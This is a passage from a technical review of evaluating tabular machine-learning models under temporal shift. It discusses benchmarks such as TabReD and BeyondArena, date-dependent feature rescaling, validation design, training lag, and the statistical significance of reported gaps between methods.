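| TabulaRNN | 0.559 | 0.653 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| SAINT | 0.562 | 0.600 | 0.772 | 0.728 |
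| Average | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.751 |

The AUC was higher on the random split for all seven models, by 0.057 on average. Guessing scores 0.5, so the models beat guessing by an average of 0.139 on the random split but only 0.082 on the later flights. The order of the models also changed, with TabulaRNN second on the random split and sixth on the later flights.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to time leakage. This makes sense for flights, because a storm can delay dozens at once, and a random split puts some of those in the training set and others in the test set. Accuracy is less informative. It rose by 0.018 on average but fell for three of the seven models, probably because most flights are on time and a model can score well by rarely predicting a delay.

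The comparison covers only two weeks, so the later test set spans about three days. If those days were unusual, that could account for part of the drop. Xu and colleagues didn't report variation across seeds for this comparison or include a GBDT in it.

They also tested how far back the training records should go. Models trained on flights from July and August 2020 predicted delays in September and October better than models trained on March to August, when the pandemic had disrupted air traffic most. The AUC was higher by 0.010 for CatBoost, a GBDT program, by 0.020 for an MLP and by 0.023 for AutoInt. The longer period includes the shorter one, so adding the records from March to June made the predictions worse.

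### BeyondArena: random, temporal and grouped tasks

TabReD has only eight tables, all of them large. *Beyond IID* introduces BeyondArena, a broader benchmark of 142 tables that its researchers selected by hand from 1,128 candidates. They compared 11 models on training sets of 100 to one million rows.

Each table belongs to one of three task types, depending on how someone would use the predictions. Random tasks split the records at random. Temporal tasks test on records from after the training period. Grouped tasks keep all the records of one customer, hospital or country together in either the training set or the test set, so the model is tested only on groups that were not in its training data.

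The two analysts, Alice and Bob, have the same file of card transactions. Bob's task is temporal because he has to stop new frauds, while Alice's is random because she looks for past ones. Alice's transactions are not independent, since one thief may have made several of them. But they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping labelled and unlabelled ones would not change their joint distribution, which is all a random split requires. In the example of the five flats, Alice's position is like that of someone estimating a missing price for 22 March after the month had ended. That person would already have the sales of 15 and 29 March, so using them would not be leakage.

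For temporal tasks, the researchers first decide how far ahead the model must predict in practice, then create several splits by moving the test window back through the table. Suppose a lender has the same number of loans from each year between 2015 and 2024 and needs predictions one year ahead. The first split trains on 2015–2023 and tests on 2024, and the second trains on 2015–2022 and tests on 2023. They don't use splits that leave less than half of the data for training, so the last one trains on 2015–2019 and tests on 2020. This gives five test years, so one unusual year affects the result less.

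Across all temporal tasks, tabular foundation models did worse than tuned GBDTs and neural networks. But 57% of the temporal tables have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models do poorly on large tables. Two of the three foundation models in the main comparison, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT, ran only on tables with up to 100,000 training rows. For larger tables, the researchers substituted the score of a random forest with default settings, so part of the foundation models' apparent weakness on temporal data comes from the random forest's scores.

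They checked the role of size in three ways:

- When they kept only the 120 tables with up to 100,000 training rows, the foundation models came close to the traditional ones on several types of task where they had trailed.
- On the 22 larger tables, they compared TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, which can process tables of that size. Both fell far behind the traditional models, so the weakness on large tables is real.
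- They fitted a linear model that predicts the rank of the best foundation model on each table from its size, type of task, number of columns and kinds of feature. Only a size above 100,000 rows and a grouped split had a statistically significant effect.

The evidence that time matters little is weaker than the number 142 makes it seem. Judging by the percentages, the benchmark has 21 to 23 temporal tables, 12 or 13 of them with more than 100,000 rows. That leaves nine or ten smaller tables for testing foundation models on later records, too few to detect a moderate effect. Some of the researchers also developed TabPFN or TabICL, and four are affiliated with Prior Labs, which builds tabular foundation models. Their conclusion does not especially favour those models, though, since it leaves large and grouped tables as unsolved problems.

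The researchers also tested whether their results held when they changed parts of their procedure. On two grouped tables, they replaced the grouped test split with a random one and compared the model rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The values were 0.49 and 0.60, so roughly a quarter and a fifth of model pairs swapped places. Choosing validation data at random from the training period barely changed the average ranking on temporal and grouped tasks, but it made predictions worse.

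How the researchers handled the column that identifies the group affected the ranking of models almost as much as the test split did. When each record in a group has its own target, they normally delete this column so that models can't memorise it. Keeping it changed the ranking substantially, with a tau of only 0.43. Choices about text columns and about adjusting predicted probabilities affected the ranking less (tau between 0.85 and 1), although adjusting the probabilities usually improved the scores.

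### Giving the model the date

Most of the models above treat a record from last week the same as one from three years ago. The obvious remedy is to give them the date as an input. In their earlier paper on temporal shift, Cai and Ye converted the date into numbers describing the long-term trend and repeating cycles, such as the day of the week, and added these to the other features.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, use the date differently, because the same value can mean different things at different times. Suppose loan applicants earn $40,000 on average in 2010, with a standard deviation of $10,000, and $50,000 in 2020, with a standard deviation of $12,500. An income of $50,000 is then one standard deviation above average in 2010 but only average in 2020.

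Their method rescales each feature x according to the date t:

new value = γ(t) × YJ(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

Here γ changes the scale and β shifts the values up or down. If β is −4 in both years and γ falls from 1/10,000 in 2010 to 1/12,500 in 2020, an income of $50,000 becomes 1 in 2010 and 0 in 2020. The Yeo–Johnson transformation, YJ, changes how lopsided the distribution is. It has no effect when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5, it turns the values 3, 8 and 15 into 2, 4 and 6, which pulls in a long tail of high values.

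A small network, trained together with the prediction model, computes γ, β and λ from the date. This resembles the normalised house prices in *ZIN*, but it rescales the inputs instead of the target and needs no statistics from the test years. The network has to extrapolate to later dates, so if incomes jump after the last training date, its values will still fit the old trend.

Cai and Ye tested the method on the TabReD tables with 15 runs per model. The next table gives average ranks among the 20 methods they compared (lower is better). TabM is a network that imitates an ensemble of MLPs.

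| Model | No date | Date as extra input | Date-dependent rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | 16.000 | 14.375 | 11.000 |
| MLP with embeddings | 10.875 | 11.250 | 10.000 |
| TabM | 7.250 | 5.125 | 3.500 |
| XGBoost | 6.375 | – | – |
| CatBoost | 4.375 | – | – |

Rescaling improved all three networks, by 2.09% on average for the plain MLP. Cai and Ye applied it to the inputs, inside the network and to the output, but rescaling the inputs alone gave 87% of the improvement.

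They write that TabM with rescaling is, to their knowledge, the first neural method to outperform GBDTs consistently on such data. The scores on individual tables support a weaker claim. Rescaled TabM is clearly better than CatBoost on Ecom Offers and Cooking Time, clearly worse on HomeCredit Default and Weather, and within one standard deviation across runs on the other four tables. On HomeCredit Default, the AUC is 0.8457 for rescaled TabM, 0.8620 for CatBoost and 0.8644 for XGBoost, so a lender would still choose a GBDT.

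The plain MLP baseline in Cai and Ye's comparison has an AUC of 0.5508 on HomeCredit Default, little better than guessing, while Rubachev and colleagues got 0.8545 from theirs. Cai and Ye also choose validation data differently, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trains a foundation model to handle drift before applying it to any real table. The original TabPFN trains on millions of synthetic tables. A random causal model generates each one, and its links determine how strongly one variable affects another. Helli and colleagues let some of these links change gradually over time, and a second random model determines how they change. In one table, for instance, the effect of income on default might weaken steadily from period to period. After training on about 30 million such tables, the network has learned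 to look for trends in the relation between inputs and target and to continue them.

They tested it on 18 small tables, ten real and eight synthetic. For each table, they picked three random periods as cuts, and for each cut they trained on the records before it and tested on those after it. The figures below are scores on the later records, and the baseline is the best of the other methods.

| Tables | Accuracy, best baseline | Accuracy, Drift-Resilient TabPFN | AUC, best baseline | AUC, Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
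|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 synthetic | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.749 | 0.844 |
| 10 real | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| All 18 | 0.688 | 0.744 | 0.786 | 0.832 |

Nearly all of the gain in AUC comes from the synthetic tables. On the real tables the gain is 0.002, well within the confidence interval of ±0.01. Accuracy on the real tables improved by 2.4 points, and the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies better. Helli and colleagues explain that the synthetic tables shift more strongly on average and that real shifts are more complicated and harder to extrapolate. The synthetic test tables may also resemble the ones the model trained on. The method works only on small tables, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of rows, and some of the real tables had to be reduced.

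Helli and colleagues also trained the standard methods on three versions of the data: with the period as an extra column, without it, and with only the records of the latest period. CatBoost's AUC on the synthetic tables was 0.730 with the period, 0.613 without it and 0.684 with the latest period only. On the real tables, the period column made little difference (0.796 with it, 0.794 without), and training on the latest period alone lowered the AUC to 0.752. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for the flights of 2020, where leaving out the older months helped. This is probably because two months of flights are still a large training set, while one period of a small table may hold too few records to learn from.

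## Where to place the cut and how to choose validation data

Before fitting any model, a researcher decides where to put the cut, which side to train on, how far back the training records reach, how much time to leave between training and test records, and which records to use for choosing settings. On some tables these decisions change the score more than the choice of model does.

### Position, direction and gap

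Moving the cut can make a shift appear or disappear. Suppose buyers pay $200 per square foot for houses built before 1960 and $260 for newer ones, and a researcher always tests on houses built in the thirty years after the cut. With a cut at 1920, the training and test houses sell at the same rate, so no shift reduces accuracy. With a cut at 1960, the model undervalues every 2,000-square-foot test house by $120,000. With a cut at 1980, the training data contain both rates, and a model that has the year as an input can learn the higher one.

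The position of the cut determines how many records the model trains on and how far the test records are from them in year or age. Moving the cut in the house-price task from 1920 to 1950 gave the models more training houses and brought the test houses closer to them in build year, so either change could explain an improvement in the scores. To separate the two effects, a researcher can use the same test houses for every cut, such as those built in the 1990s, and draw the same number of training houses each time.

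A split by date of observation also has a fixed direction, because a firm can't train on sales that haven't happened yet. A split by year of construction can go either way, and researchers have trained on old houses to predict new ones and on new houses to predict old ones. The two directions differ in difficulty. Suppose old houses have between 800 and 2,000 square feet and new ones between 800 and 4,000. A model trained on the old houses has to extrapolate for any house above 2,000 square feet, but a model trained on the new houses doesn't have to extrapolate on size.

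A time-ordered split may also need a gap between the last training record and the first test record, because some outcomes arrive late. A bank that predicts default within a year has to wait a year to learn each loan's outcome, so on 1 January 2024 it knows the outcomes only for loans granted up to the start of 2023. If a researcher trains on all loans granted up to the end of 2023 and tests on those from 2024, the model learns from outcomes that nobody knew when the test period began. Leaving the 2023 loans out of the training data fixes this. A gap longer than the real delay makes the test harder than the real task, because it leaves out records that the bank would have had.

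TabReD and BeyondArena slide the test window along the table, which gives several scores instead of one. These scores are not independent because the windows share most of their training records, so five windows provide less evidence than five separate tables would.

### The error across test bins

Researchers often divide the test range into bins, such as decades of construction, and compute the error in each. In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu and colleagues summarise these errors in three ways. If there are m test bins and Lₑ is the average loss in bin e, then

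mean = (1/m) Σ Lₑ

spread = √[ Σ (Lₑ − mean)² / (m − 1) ]

maximum = max Lₑ

Suppose a model's errors in five successive test periods are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. The mean is 0.45, the standard deviation is 0.16 and the maximum is 0.70. The mean weights all periods equally, regardless of how many houses each contains. If the first three periods have 4,000 houses each, the fourth has 2,000 and the last has 1,000, the average error over all 15,000 houses is 0.39.

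The choice between the mean and the maximum can change which method looks best. In *ZIN*, Lin and colleagues report both for the normalised house prices:

| Method | Mean error | Error in the worst test period |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| HRM | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | 0.334 | 0.482 |

ZIN is best both on the mean and in the worst period. IRM beats ERM and HRM on the mean but loses to both in the worst period. The worst-period error is closer to the theory behind invariant learning, which aims to minimize a model's error in its worst environment. A firm that values thousands of homes and cares about its total error would choose the average over all homes.

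The maximum error across bins depends heavily on the width of the bins. Suppose a model has a true mean squared error of 0.40 for houses of every age, with normally distributed errors, and the test set has 2,500 houses. With five bins of 500 houses, the worst bin will have an error of about 0.43 on average, by chance alone. With 50 bins of 50 houses, that rises to about 0.6. Worst-period errors from two papers are therefore comparable only if the bins are the same. The mean across bins changes much less, because overestimates in some narrow bins offset underestimates in others.

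Wide bins can hide changes in error. If the error is 0.30 for houses from the 1950s and 0.70 for houses from the 1990s, a single bin covering both decades shows only one combined figure. Test bins don't have to match the bins that invariant learning methods use for their training penalties, where narrow bins cause different problems than they do in testing.

### A test window chosen for its difficulty

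Lin and colleagues picked the test range for the server-load task in *Continuous Invariance Learning* after looking at the data. The task comes from Alipay, a Chinese payment company whose cloud system adds computing resources when it expects servers to be busy. The goal is to predict whether a server's processor use is above 13%, the threshold the system uses for scheduling. The 10 input features include network flow and the number of containers (isolated units of running software). The data are split by minute of the day.

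They tested on the hours from 10:00 to 15:00 because the workload varies most then, and trained on the rest of the day. For the methods that need environments, they divided the training hours into 60-minute bins.

| Method | Accuracy, training hours | Accuracy, 10:00–15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.97 | 57.38 |
| GroupDRO | 91.99 | 59.65 |
| REx, bins | 89.90 | 65.86 |
| IRMv1, bins | 88.31 | 66.49 |
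| CIL | 81.25 | 71.29 |

ERM loses more than 32 points in the test hours, its largest drop on the paper's three real tables. CIL is 13.91 points ahead of ERM and 4.80 ahead of the best alternative.

The models trained on records from both sides of the window, including 9:59 and 15:01, so this split doesn't test extrapolation as a cut at 1950 or at age 50 does. If the relation between traffic and processor use drifted slowly through the day, models trained on records from just before and just after the window would predict well inside it. ERM's accuracy still fell sharply, which suggests that the middle of the day differs from the rest, rather than that it is far from the training data.

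Lin and colleagues chose the window for its instability, so ERM's score there is probably close to its worst for any five-hour window and doesn't show how much accuracy ordinary training usually loses across hours. A fairer design would start the window at each full hour. The resulting 24 splits would show whether CIL also helps between 2:00 and 7:00, or reduces accuracy when nothing shifts. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often processor use exceeds 13% in the test hours, so the score from always predicting the same class is unknown.

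A deliberately hard window is useful for a stress test. A cloud operator cares most about the busiest hours, when a wrong prediction is most likely to slow the service. But the operator would also have training records from those hours.

### Choosing settings without the test records

A researcher can find the settings that work best beyond the cut only by using records from beyond the cut, but choosing settings on the test records makes the test unfair. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 73% on the older customers in the fraud task, and chance moves each measured score by about 1.5 points. The best of the ten measured scores will be about 75.3% on average. This 2.3-point gain comes from luck alone and is larger than CIL's lead over the best alternative on that task.

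Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made this problem prominent in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They worked with images, and their environments were things like photographs and sketches rather than years, but the three ways of choosing settings that they compared carry over to a table of houses built between 1900 and 1950:

- **Validation records from the training environments.** The researcher sets aside some houses from every decade. This is easy, but it rewards whatever works before 1950.
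- **One environment left out.** The researcher trains on four decades, validates on the fifth, and repeats this for each decade. Leaving out the 1920s asks the model to fill a hole in the middle, so for a cut at 1950 the result for the 1940s is the most relevant.
- **Validation records from the test environment.** The researcher chooses settings using houses built after 1950. This shows what a method could achieve with perfect choices, but a firm without such houses can't do it.

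Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They gave ordinary training and the specialised methods the same tuning effort on seven image datasets, and carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best of the others. Their result may not hold for tables, but it made tuning the baseline as important as tuning the new method.

The housing and insurance papers give little detail about tuning. Liu and colleagues are clearest about the income task, where they took validation records from the training groups, the easy option above. They mention no validation data for house prices. For *ZIN*, Lin and colleagues answered yes when the conference asked whether they had specified their data splits, their settings and how they chose them. The main text gives the network sizes and the default of two inferred environments, but for house prices it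 mentions only a training set and a test set.

In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin and colleagues list CIL's final settings without saying how they chose them. The penalty strength is 100,000 for house prices and 10,000 for insurance fraud and server load. Training lasts 1,500 steps for fraud and 1,000 for the other two. These differences imply some kind of search, but the paper doesn't describe a validation set for it.

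They do report how the test accuracy on the server-load task depends on two of the settings, which makes it possible to see how much tuning matters:

| Setting | Value | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength | 100 | 86.91 | 67.60 |
| | 1,000 | 84.47 | 70.01 |
| | 10,000 | 84.17 | 70.40 |
| | 1,000,000 | 83.95 | 70.35 |
| Width of the networks that predict the time | 32 | 84.37 | 64.24 |
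| | 64 | 84.17 | 70.40 |
| | 256 | 85.57 | 68.12 |
| | 512 | 85.28 | 68.77 |

Training accuracy is a poor guide to choosing settings here. It is highest at a penalty of 100 and a width of 256, but these settings lower test accuracy by about two to three points. The experiment's standard settings are a penalty of 10,000 and a width of 64. That width has the best test accuracy, and that penalty has nearly the best. This would be expected if the test hours had influenced the choice, but a good guess would also produce it. Most of the settings still beat IRMv1's 66.49%, so tuning can't explain all of CIL's lead on this task.

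The baselines had their own advantage on the artificial data, where Lin and colleagues tried several numbers of bins for each baseline and set out to report the one with the best test score. They didn't always do so. For REx on one of the artificial series, they report 46.46% with eight bins, but their appendix gives 55.80% with four.

### Training lag and validation bias

For time-ordered splits, the usual practice is to validate on the latest records before the cut. This imitates the real task, in which a model always predicts later records, but it keeps the records most like the test records out of training. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye measured how much this hurts performance on the eight TabReD tables.

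Training lag, the time between the last training record and the test period, is a separate effect from validation bias, which arises when the validation records are much closer to the training records than the test records are. A network's training usually stops when its validation error stops improving. If the validation records closely resemble the training records, that error may keep improving long after predictions for later records have started to get worse.

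The next table illustrates the designs with an invented file that has 12 months of records before a test in months 13 and 14. The gains are Cai and Ye's measurements, averaged over three networks and eight datasets. The networks are an MLP with embeddings, TabM, and ModernNCA, which predicts from similar training records, much like TabR.

| Design | Training months | Validation months | Average gain |
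|---|---|---|---|
| Old training records, validation soon after them | 1–6 | 7–8 | – |
| Old training records, validation just before the test | 1–6 | 11–12 | +0.59% |
| Recent training records, validation just before the test | 5–10 | 11–12 | +2.21% |
| Recent training records, validation just before them | 5–10 | 3–4 | +1.30% |

The top two rows use the same training records, so the gain of 0.59% comes from the validation records alone. The test starts six months after the training data end. Validation records from months 11 and 12 start four months after the training data end, so they imitate the test better when selecting the model's settings than records from months 7 and 8, which directly follow the training data.

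The second and third rows have the same validation records, but training on months 5–10 instead of months 1–6 reduces the lag from six months to two. This adds 1.62%, nearly three times the gain from reducing validation bias. ModernNCA gains the most, 2.19%, which fits its reliance on similar training records.

The averages combine very different results across tables. Sberbank Housing accounts for about three quarters of the 1.62%, and Ecom Offers for nearly all of the rest. On the other six tables, gains and losses almost cancel out. With the more recent training records, ModernNCA's error on Sberbank Housing fell from 0.2836 to 0.2430, but all three networks got slightly worse on Weather. Training lag is therefore a serious problem for home prices, where the market changes over time, but the data don't show that it matters for tables in general.

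The effect of validation bias is also uneven. TabM gained 0.83%, the most of the three, which Cai and Ye attribute to ensembles being especially sensitive to biased validation. The results don't support a general claim about ensembles, because about three quarters of that gain again comes from one table, Sberbank Housing, and TabM did worse with the less biased validation records on loan defaults and delivery times.

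The last row of the table gives results for an unusual choice, validating on records from before the training period. If the data drift at a steady rate, records from two months earlier differ from the training data about as much as records from two months later. Cai and Ye compared the distributions of records from different dates and found that the difference depended mostly on the time between them, which supports the idea. Validating backwards gave results 0.91% worse than validating forwards, a smaller difference than the 1.62% gain from a shorter lag.

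Based on these results, they recommend validating on the earliest records and training on all the later ones up to the cut. In the example, that means validating on months 1 and 2 and training on months 3–12. The lag is then zero, and the validation records are about as far from the training period as the test records are.

The assumption of steady drift fails when records are spread unevenly over time. Cai and Ye kept the number of validation records fixed, so in a table with few early records the validation set may cover many more months than the test set. They found the most uneven sampling in Sberbank Housing and Ecom Offers, the same tables where backward validation worked least like forward validation.

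### Random validation records from before the cut

Cai and Ye also tried a simpler split, which draws the validation records at random from everything before the cut. They compared both this split and their own with TabReD's original split, which validates on the latest records. All three splits use the same test records. The table shows results for six of their eleven models and the average for all eleven.

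| Model | Gain, random validation | Gain, earliest records as validation | Change in standard deviation, random | Change in standard deviation, earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MLP | +4.30% | +3.50% | +2% | +30% |
| TabR | +2.00% | +2.20% | +224% | +82% |
| ModernNCA | +2.53% | +2.49% | +75% | −11% |
| TabM | +1.51% | +1.25% | +44% | +38% |
| XGBoost | +1.79% | +2.06% | +456% | −15% |
| CatBoost | +2.09% | +2.37% | +105% | −31% |
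| Average of 11 models | +2.17% | +2.18% | +154% | +17% |

The two splits improve the scores by the same amount on average, but the scores vary much more with random validation. Part of that difference comes from how Cai and Ye measured it. For random validation, they pooled 45 runs from three random splits with 15 seeds each, so the standard deviation includes differences between splits. Their own split is fixed, so its standard deviation reflects only the seeds. The pooled figure fairly describes what a user would experience, since a user who splits at random gets one arbitrary split, but it doesn't show that training itself is less stable.

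A random validation split doesn't leak the test period, even though the records are dated, because every validation record comes from before the cut. Suppose a firm has home sales from 2015 to 2023 and tests on 2024. It can set aside a random fifth of those sales for validation, and no sale from 2024 will influence the model or its settings.

The leak between neighbouring sales now affects only the validation error, which will be too low, perhaps 5% when the error on sales from 2024 is 15%. This is harmless if the settings that do best on the validation records also do best in 2024, but they may not. For example, if the firm is choosing how many similar sales a model should average, copying the single nearest sale may have the lowest error on the random validation records and do badly in 2024. The firm will then have chosen a worse model, but the test score will still correctly measure its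 error on 2024 sales.

Random validation probably helps because it removes the lag between the training data and the test period. It puts four fifths of the sales from December 2023 into training, whereas validating on the latest records would keep all of them out. TabR's error on Sberbank Housing was 0.2676 with TabReD's split, 0.2384 with random validation and 0.2370 with the earliest records as validation. Its poor results on later records in TabReD are therefore partly due to the choice of validation data, which kept the most recent sales out of training.

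These gains come mostly from the same two tables as before, Sberbank Housing and Ecom Offers, which account for nearly all of XGBoost's 2.06%. On home prices, XGBoost's error fell from 0.2475 to 0.2262 when only the validation records changed. The errors of XGBoost, CatBoost and TabM under TabReD's split are within 0.001 of each other, so the choice of validation data mattered far more on this table than the choice among these models. On loan defaults, TabM did best with the original split. Its AUC fell from 0.8549 to 0.8282 with random validation and to 0.8290 with the earliest records. XGBoost's AUC fell to 0.8452 with random validation but rose slightly, from 0.8627 to 0.8644, with the earliest records. Part of the plain MLP's gain also comes from this table, where its AUC rose from 0.473, worse than guessing, to 0.551 with the earliest records.

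The benefit of Cai and Ye's split may be smaller on other tables, because they worked out the split from test results on the eight TabReD tables and then measured the benefit on the same tables. BeyondArena also gives reason for caution, because it found that random validation made predictions worse on temporal and grouped tasks, though with different tables and models.

The researcher can also avoid the lag, and still validate on a realistic period, by choosing the settings on the latest records and then refitting the model with those settings on all records up to the cut. Cai and Ye's comparison doesn't include this step. Refitting is simple for GBDTs, where the number of trees carries over, but harder for networks, because the researcher has to decide how long to train without a validation error to watch.

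### Cycles in the data

The cut also determines which part of a yearly or weekly cycle the test records come from. If a model is trained on sales from January to September and tested on sales from October to December, its training data contain no end-of-year winter sales, so its errors will mix the effects of season and trend.

Cai and Ye found clear yearly and weekly cycles in the Homesite Insurance table, along with a trend. They then looked at the features that a plain MLP had built from the same records and found that these preserved little more than the difference between weekdays and weekends. The features that they derive from the date t are meant to restore the cycles. For a cycle of length T, these features are

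sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

For a yearly cycle, 31 December and 1 January have almost the same values, although their day numbers, 365 and 1, are far apart. Higher values of k describe faster changes within the year. The encoding uses cycles of a year, a month, a week and a day, and a network layer learns how to combine them. The date on a standardised scale can be added as an input to represent the trend.

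This improved the scores by 0.54% on average over three networks. Adding the date as a plain number made them 0.05% worse, and splitting it into year, month, day, hour, minute and second made them 0.39% worse. The plain MLP gained 1.31%, with about three quarters of the gain coming from Sberbank Housing, while the MLP with embeddings gained almost nothing. No method can reliably learn a yearly cycle from less than a year of training records, and telling a cycle from a trend takes at least two years of them.

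### A design for ten years of home sales

Suppose a firm has a table of home sales from January 2015 to December 2024. It fits a new pricing model every January and uses it for the whole year. Sales reach the firm's files two months after they take place, so on 1 January 2024 it has the sales through October 2023.

The test should copy this routine. Each test period is one calendar year, preceded by a two-month gap. Using five test years leaves at least four years of sales for the earliest model and keeps one unusual year from deciding the result. For each test year, the firm chooses its settings on the last twelve months of known sales, with the same two-month gap, and then refits the model on all known sales.

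| Test year | Training sales while choosing settings | Validation sales | Training sales for the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | January 2015 – August 2018 | November 2018 – October 2019 | January 2015 – October 2019 |
| 2021 | January 2015 – August 2019 | November 2019 – October 2020 | January 2015 – October 2020 |
| 2022 | January 2015 – August 2020 | November 2020 – October 2021 | January 2015 – October 2021 |
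| 2023 | January 2015 – August 2021 | November 2021 – October 2022 | January 2015 – October 2022 |
| 2024 | January 2015 – August 2022 | November 2022 – October 2023 | January 2015 – October 2023 |

Refitting the model matters here because Cai and Ye found that training lag hurt performance most on home prices. Without refitting, the model for 2024 would not be trained on any sales after August 2022. The firm can also try random validation and Cai and Ye's split on the same test years, but it has to choose among the three approaches before it looks at the final test year.

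Because GBDTs can't extrapolate to higher prices, the firm can divide each price by the district's average price, computed from the sales on file at the time. If the average is $400,000 and a home sells for $440,000, the target is 1.10. Unlike the normalised price in *ZIN*, this target uses no future information, so the firm can convert a prediction back into dollars by multiplying it by the current average.

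For each test year, the firm computes the error over all homes, then takes the mean, spread and maximum over the five years. It should also compute the error for each quarter. If the error over the five years averages 10% in the first quarter and 14% in the fourth, the model is going out of date, and fitting it twice a year may be worth the effort. A single test year couldn't show this, because its fourth quarter may be hard to predict for other reasons.

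The firm will probably change its inputs or its type of model after seeing the first results. It should make those changes using only the test years 2020 to 2023, then run the final version once on 2024.

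## Variation across runs and the size of reported gaps

A firm that runs its final pricing model once on 2024 sales gets a single figure, such as an average error of 11%. Another random seed, a slightly different set of sales or another test year would have produced a different figure. Before concluding that this model beats one with an error of 12%, the firm needs to know how much each figure varies for reasons unrelated to model quality.

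Five things can move the figure:

| Source of variation | How to measure it | Part of a standard deviation over five seeds? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | train again with other random choices | yes |
| Sample of training records | train again on a redrawn sample | no |
| Sample of test records | score the same model on other records from beyond the cut | no |
| Tuning | repeat the whole search for settings | no |
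| Choice of cut | move the cut and repeat everything | no |

Papers usually report a mean and standard deviation over five runs, but these runs repeat only the training. Lin and colleagues say only that the runs behind their housing and fraud scores are independent. But a split at 1950 or at age 50 puts the same records on each side in every run, so their standard deviations probably measure only the variation due to the random seed.

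### What the seed changes

A seed normally fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training records. On house prices, Lai and Wang used all the training houses at every step, so the order couldn't matter, and their ten repetitions differed mainly in the starting weights. Even so, ERM's squared error on the newer houses had a mean of 0.441 and a standard deviation of 0.044, compared with a standard deviation of 0.002 on the training houses.

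The likely reason is that the training houses determine what a network predicts for houses built up to 1950 but only loosely constrain its predictions for later ones. Two networks can agree on nearly every house from 1930 and still make different predictions for houses from 1990. GroupDRO shows the same pattern, with standard deviations of 0.003 on the training houses and 0.088 on the newer ones. Rubachev and colleagues also found more variation between seeds on later records. A researcher who uses a random split to decide how many seeds to run will therefore run too few for a split by year.

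A small standard deviation across runs can also mislead. In Lai and Wang's comparison, HRM and TIVA used linear models, which tend to reach almost the same fit whatever the starting weights. Their standard deviations on the newer houses were 0.0025 and 0.0019, the smallest of all the methods, though neither method had a low error. Training on a different sample of old houses would have changed both fits, and running more seeds does not measure by how much.

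Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared several of these sources of variation on five deep-learning tasks. Redrawing the data affected the scores more than changing the starting weights did. They recommended varying as many sources as possible at once, because repeated runs that change only one make a result look more certain than it is. None of their tasks split the data by year, which would add another source of variation.

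Papers also use the "±" sign for different quantities. Zhao and colleagues plot the mean plus or minus half the maximum deviation over five runs. Half the maximum deviation is typically about 1.2 standard deviations if they measure it between the best and worst runs, or about 0.7 if they measure it from the mean. Their bars therefore can't be compared directly with standard deviations in other papers.

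### Testing the house-price gaps

CIL scored 79.29% on the houses built after 1950, with a standard deviation of 0.77 points over five runs. ERM scored 73.94%, with a standard deviation of 5.04. Welch's t-test compares two averages whose standard deviations differ. It divides the gap by the uncertainty of the gap:

t = (79.29 − 73.94) / √(0.77²/5 + 5.04²/5) = 5.35 / 2.28 = 2.35

With so few runs, the gap has a p-value of about 0.08. If the two methods had the same true accuracy, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about 8% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to 11.6 points.

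The same calculation for the other main comparisons gives:

| Task | CIL compared with | Gap in points | t | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | ERM | 5.35 | 2.35 | 0.08 | −0.9 to 11.6 |
| Houses | IRMv1, continuous | 3.89 | 6.94 | 0.0002 | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| Houses | GroupDRO | 4.53 | 8.13 | below 0.0001 | 3.2 to 5.8 |
| Fraud | ERM | 2.17 | 2.61 | 0.03 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| Fraud | REx, ten bins | 1.81 | 2.00 | 0.09 | −0.3 to 3.9 |
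| Fraud | REx, two bins | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.5 | −1.2 to 2.4 |

The largest gap on house prices, CIL's lead over ERM, is thus the least certain of the three, and the true difference may be large or zero. CIL's leads over IRMv1 and GroupDRO are well beyond seed noise, because the scores of all three methods barely changed from run to run.

A single unusual run could explain the standard deviation of 5.04 for ordinary training (ERM). The reported mean and standard deviation fit four runs at 76.2% and one at 64.9%, in which case ERM usually beats every rival except CIL. They fit four runs at 71.7% and one at 83.0% equally well, in which case ERM usually loses to half of its rivals. Listing the five individual scores would take one line in an appendix and show whether either case is right.

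The same problem affects IIBNet, whose standard deviation is 12.60 on houses and 18.04 on fraud. Its mean of 69.17% on fraud would fit four runs at about 77%, above CIL, and one that collapsed to 37%. When runs split this way, the mean is not close to any of them, so researchers should report the median and how often training fails.

Lin and colleagues count CIL's small variance on house prices as an advantage. CIL does vary less than ERM and IIBNet, but the other six rows of their table have standard deviations between 0.74 and 1.41, so its variance is typical. Five runs also give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, a measured value of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 2.2.

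The printed standard deviations may contain errors too. The same table lists one accuracy as 885.7%, presumably a misprint for 88.57%. On the server-load task, it lists a standard deviation of 0.04 points for CIL over five runs. Three runs in the appendix, apparently with the same settings, have a standard deviation of 1.18, about 30 times as large. The means also differ (70.40% against 71.29%). Chance could easily explain the difference in means, but hardly such different standard deviations.

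The number of runs is also unclear. The main table lists five for all three real tasks, but an appendix table that repeats some of the housing and fraud figures lists three. If there were three runs, CIL's lead over ERM would have a p-value of about 0.2 on houses and 0.12 on fraud. Its lead over IRMv1 on houses would still have a p-value of about 0.007.

### Comparing many methods
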